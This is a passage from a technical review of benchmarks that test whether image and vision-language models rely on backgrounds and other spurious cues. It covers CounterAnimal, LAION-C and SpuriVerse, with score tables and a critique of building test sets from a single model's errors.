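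Salaudeen and colleagues argue against reading this as robustness, because the comparison no longer contrasts familiar data with new data. If the models never trained on these datasets, both sets of examples are out-of-distribution, and "ID accuracy" is just accuracy on another unfamiliar test. If they did, which is possible because many of the datasets are public, both sets are in-distribution.

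The subsets may also miss these models' failures, because the networks used in the search were trained on different data. To find those failures, a tester needs data that targets the associations web-trained models learn.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal for this purpose. They searched iNaturalist, a site where people share photographs of wildlife, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each. They removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand, using labels such as snow, grass, water and sky. Then they ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. Each animal's "easy" group contains the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate, and its "hard" group contains those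 with the background on which it was least accurate.

The dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees.

The table shows some of the 2024 scores. ViT-B and ViT-L are smaller and larger versions of the same kind of network, and the number after the slash is the size of the patches the network divides a picture into.

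| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B, strictly filtered | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
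| Ordinary ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Increasing the training data for ViT-B/16 from 400 million to two billion images reduced the drop by less than a point. Using a larger network or better-filtered data helped more. Additional images from the web probably contain more of the same associations.

To check that the associations exist in web data, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a still larger collection, and counted backgrounds among the 100 closest matches for each animal. They found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they counted. Few evaluators can make this check, because companies rarely publish their training data.

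Training on captions doesn't always stop a model from relying on the background, even when the captions mention the grass as well as the bear. Wang and colleagues prove that a simplified linear version of CLIP still relies on a background that is prominent enough and strongly tied to the object in the captions. They also tested coloured digits, including a setting with two classes where the shape indicated the label 75% of the time and the colour 90% of the time. When the colours were reversed, training on captions gave 16.4% accuracy and ordinary training 17.1%, even though the captions named both the object and the colour perfectly.

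### How much of the drop comes from the background

The hard photographs might be harder for other reasons. A vulture in a tree may be partly hidden or hunched up, while one in the sky shows its whole outline.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation model to cut out each animal, put it on plain grey and enlarged it to fill the picture. If the background had caused the whole drop, the two groups should then have scored about the same. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the drop shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained. The background may not explain all of the other 6.5 points, because the cropping also made small animals larger.

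Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found that the background mattered even less. Their method divides a picture into regions that CLIP represents similarly, blocks the model from using each region in turn, and measures how much the match with the predicted label weakens. It counts an error as background-driven if the regions that matter most lie outside the animal. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the rate of background-driven errors rose only from 6.2% to 7.3%. By this count, the background explains about one point of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

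That count could be too low, though. Suppose CLIP calls a polar bear on grass a brown bear. The evidence for "brown bear" is in the animal's shape, so the method attributes the error to the animal. But CLIP might have answered "polar bear" if the same animal had been on snow. The missing snow would then have caused the error, even though nothing in the grass suggested a brown bear.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a more controlled test called COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image editor to put each object on 20 backgrounds. CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points on average, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Some of the loss may come from the editing.

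*SwordBench* (2026) still uses CounterAnimal's easy photographs as training and validation data, and attributes the drop on the others to CLIP's partial reliance on backgrounds. The 2025 results suggest that this reliance explains part of the drop, possibly only a small part.

### Distortions that are new to the web

Li and colleagues built their own benchmark, LAION-C, with distortions they expected to be rare even on the web. They rebuilt pictures as mosaics of other pictures, broke them into bent vertical lines, shifted strips sideways, covered them with shapes or small patches of other pictures, or changed the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They applied each distortion at five strengths. The task is to choose one of 16 broad classes, such as bird or boat, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time.

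They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the five strengths:

| | All six distortions | Mosaic | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best vision model | 67.5% | 48.8% | 97.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 80.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 84.4% | 38.1% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 35.7% |
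| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 53.1% | 29.1% |

LAION-C tests whether a model copes with an unfamiliar appearance, but not whether it copes when an association changes. Li and colleagues say they changed the inputs, P(X), and kept the relation between input and label, P(Y | X), the same. For example, a boat covered in stickers is still on water. At the strongest level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and some models still classify the pictures correctly, probably from the background visible between the stickers. Relying on backgrounds can therefore help a model on this test.

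The evidence that the distortions are new is reasonable but incomplete. LAION-C is about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it. Li and colleagues also argue that LAION-C must be further from the training data because models find it harder, but a picture can be hard without being new. When they trained a large model on other pictures with the same six distortions, its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, but it got only 14.3% on the strongest version of the sticker distortion, mostly because so little of the object was left.

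The training experiment also shows how quickly such a benchmark can stop being useful once developers train on its distortions, whether deliberately or because copies have spread across the web.

### Starting from a model's mistakes

A tester can also start from wrong answers and work back to the shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, out of 55,911 in four sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures. They asked GPT-4o which errors might come from a spurious correlation and what the misleading feature was. That left 1,717 questions, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.

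For example, a model shown a picture of a person holding an umbrella in the sun may say that it is raining. For each accepted question, Yang and colleagues generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the question if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 types of shortcut, each with its original question and ten generated pictures with the misleading feature.

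With only ten pictures with the feature and ten without, a 30-point gap can arise by chance. If a model gets 70% right with or without the feature, it has about an 11% chance of showing a gap that large in the expected direction. With three models whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one shows such a gap is about 29%. Since 64% of the accepted questions passed, chance can't explain all the passes, but it may explain some. The extra object also makes a picture busier, and adding an unrelated object to the control pictures would show how much that affects accuracy.

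The table shows a few of the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested. Those shown are all from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores don't describe the models in use now.

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
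| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the original questions, as one would expect if the same wrong answers attracted them all. Small differences between models on those questions mean little. Llama-3.2-11B had the joint best score, 37.9%, in the June 2025 preprint, but scored 25.3% in the conference version.

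Telling the models to look for misleading features before answering helped. GPT-4o's score rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original questions and fell only two points on ordinary ones. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score on the original questions to only 25.0%.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on generated pictures for most of the shortcut types and tested them on types left out of training.

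| Model and training | Original questions | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, no fine-tuning | 41.6% | 39.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, misleading pictures | 80.0% | 79.1% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, misleading and ordinary pictures | 71.2% | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no fine-tuning | 35.2% | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading pictures | 78.4% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
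| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading and ordinary pictures | 64.8% | 64.6% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. They take the losses on ordinary questions as a sign that shortcuts had been helping there. But their choice of questions allows another explanation, because in nearly every training example the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. A model could learn a new shortcut from the benchmark, which is to avoid the obvious answer. This would work on questions with new types of shortcut and fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching pictures without the misleading feature would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had learned to look at the whole scene should do well on those too.

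### Comparing other models on one model's errors

CounterAnimal and SpuriVerse both started from the errors of a particular model, so they are harder for that model by construction. Suppose models A and B each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 100 that both get wrong. On a test made of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. On a test made of B's errors, the scores are reversed, so the gap comes only from the choice of questions.

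If a test set contains only the questions model A got wrong, leaving A out doesn't make the comparison fair for the other models. Suppose A, C and D each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, but C shares 150 of A's 200 errors and D shares only 50. On the questions A got wrong, C then scores 25% and D scores 75%. C looks much worse only because it shares more of A's errors, perhaps because its developers used similar training data.

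Wang and colleagues repeated their procedure with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in place of CLIP, and called the resulting dataset CounterAnimal-I. The table compares pairs of networks with the same design but different training.

| Network and training | Drop on CounterAnimal, chosen with a CLIP model | Drop on CounterAnimal-I, chosen with an ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CLIP (OpenAI) | 23.3 | 18.3 |
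| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP (LAION-400M) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP (OpenAI) | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |

The ImageNet networks have the smaller drop in every pair on CounterAnimal, while the CLIP networks do on CounterAnimal-I. The choice of test set therefore determines which kind of training appears to make networks less dependent on backgrounds. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) used ImageNet-X, which labels pictures for factors such as pose and background, and found that CLIP models responded to backgrounds much as other models did.

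Some of the selecting model's 30-point drop must come from chance, because CounterAnimal has only about 146 photographs per group. Suppose a model is right on 70% of photographs of an animal, whatever the background. With 150 photographs on each of five backgrounds, its accuracy on the best background would still be about nine points higher, on average, than on the worst. When Wang and colleagues averaged over 80 caption wordings for each label, the selecting model's drop fell to 23.5 points. For one animal, another CLIP model did nine points better on the "hard" background than on the "easy" one.

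GPT-4o's results on SpuriVerse show the same effect. It came last of the 15 models on the original questions, all of which it had got wrong when Yang and colleagues chose them, but third on the generated pictures. The pictures are a fairer test, though not a perfect one, because GPT-4o was also used in deciding which of the 124 types to keep.

Mined test sets can still show that models share a failure. The other CLIP models also had large drops on CounterAnimal, so the hard photographs are not difficult for just one network. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy depends on spurious cues in each class, and found that these measurements had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of diverse models. The classes that cause problems for one model are therefore a good place to start looking for another model's problems, but about half of the variation between classes remains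 unexplained.

Looking inside a model is another way to find candidates. *From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP models for internal components that contributed unexpectedly strongly to confident predictions, and people then inspected the concepts involved. They found more than 220 failure cases, including spurious visual cues, writing in the picture and words with two meanings, such as "crane". CLIP handled the spurious cues better than simple linear classifiers did, but handled ambiguous words and writing much worse. The failures found this way also depend on which models the researchers examined.

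To rank models, a tester can use one model's errors to suggest a shortcut, then collect new pictures with and without it and compare each model's scores on the two groups. For polar bears, the tester would collect new photographs on snow and on grass, matched for distance and pose, and choose them before running any model on them. If new pictures are too expensive, the tester can build a separate test set from each model family's errors and report every model's score on all the sets, as in the table above.
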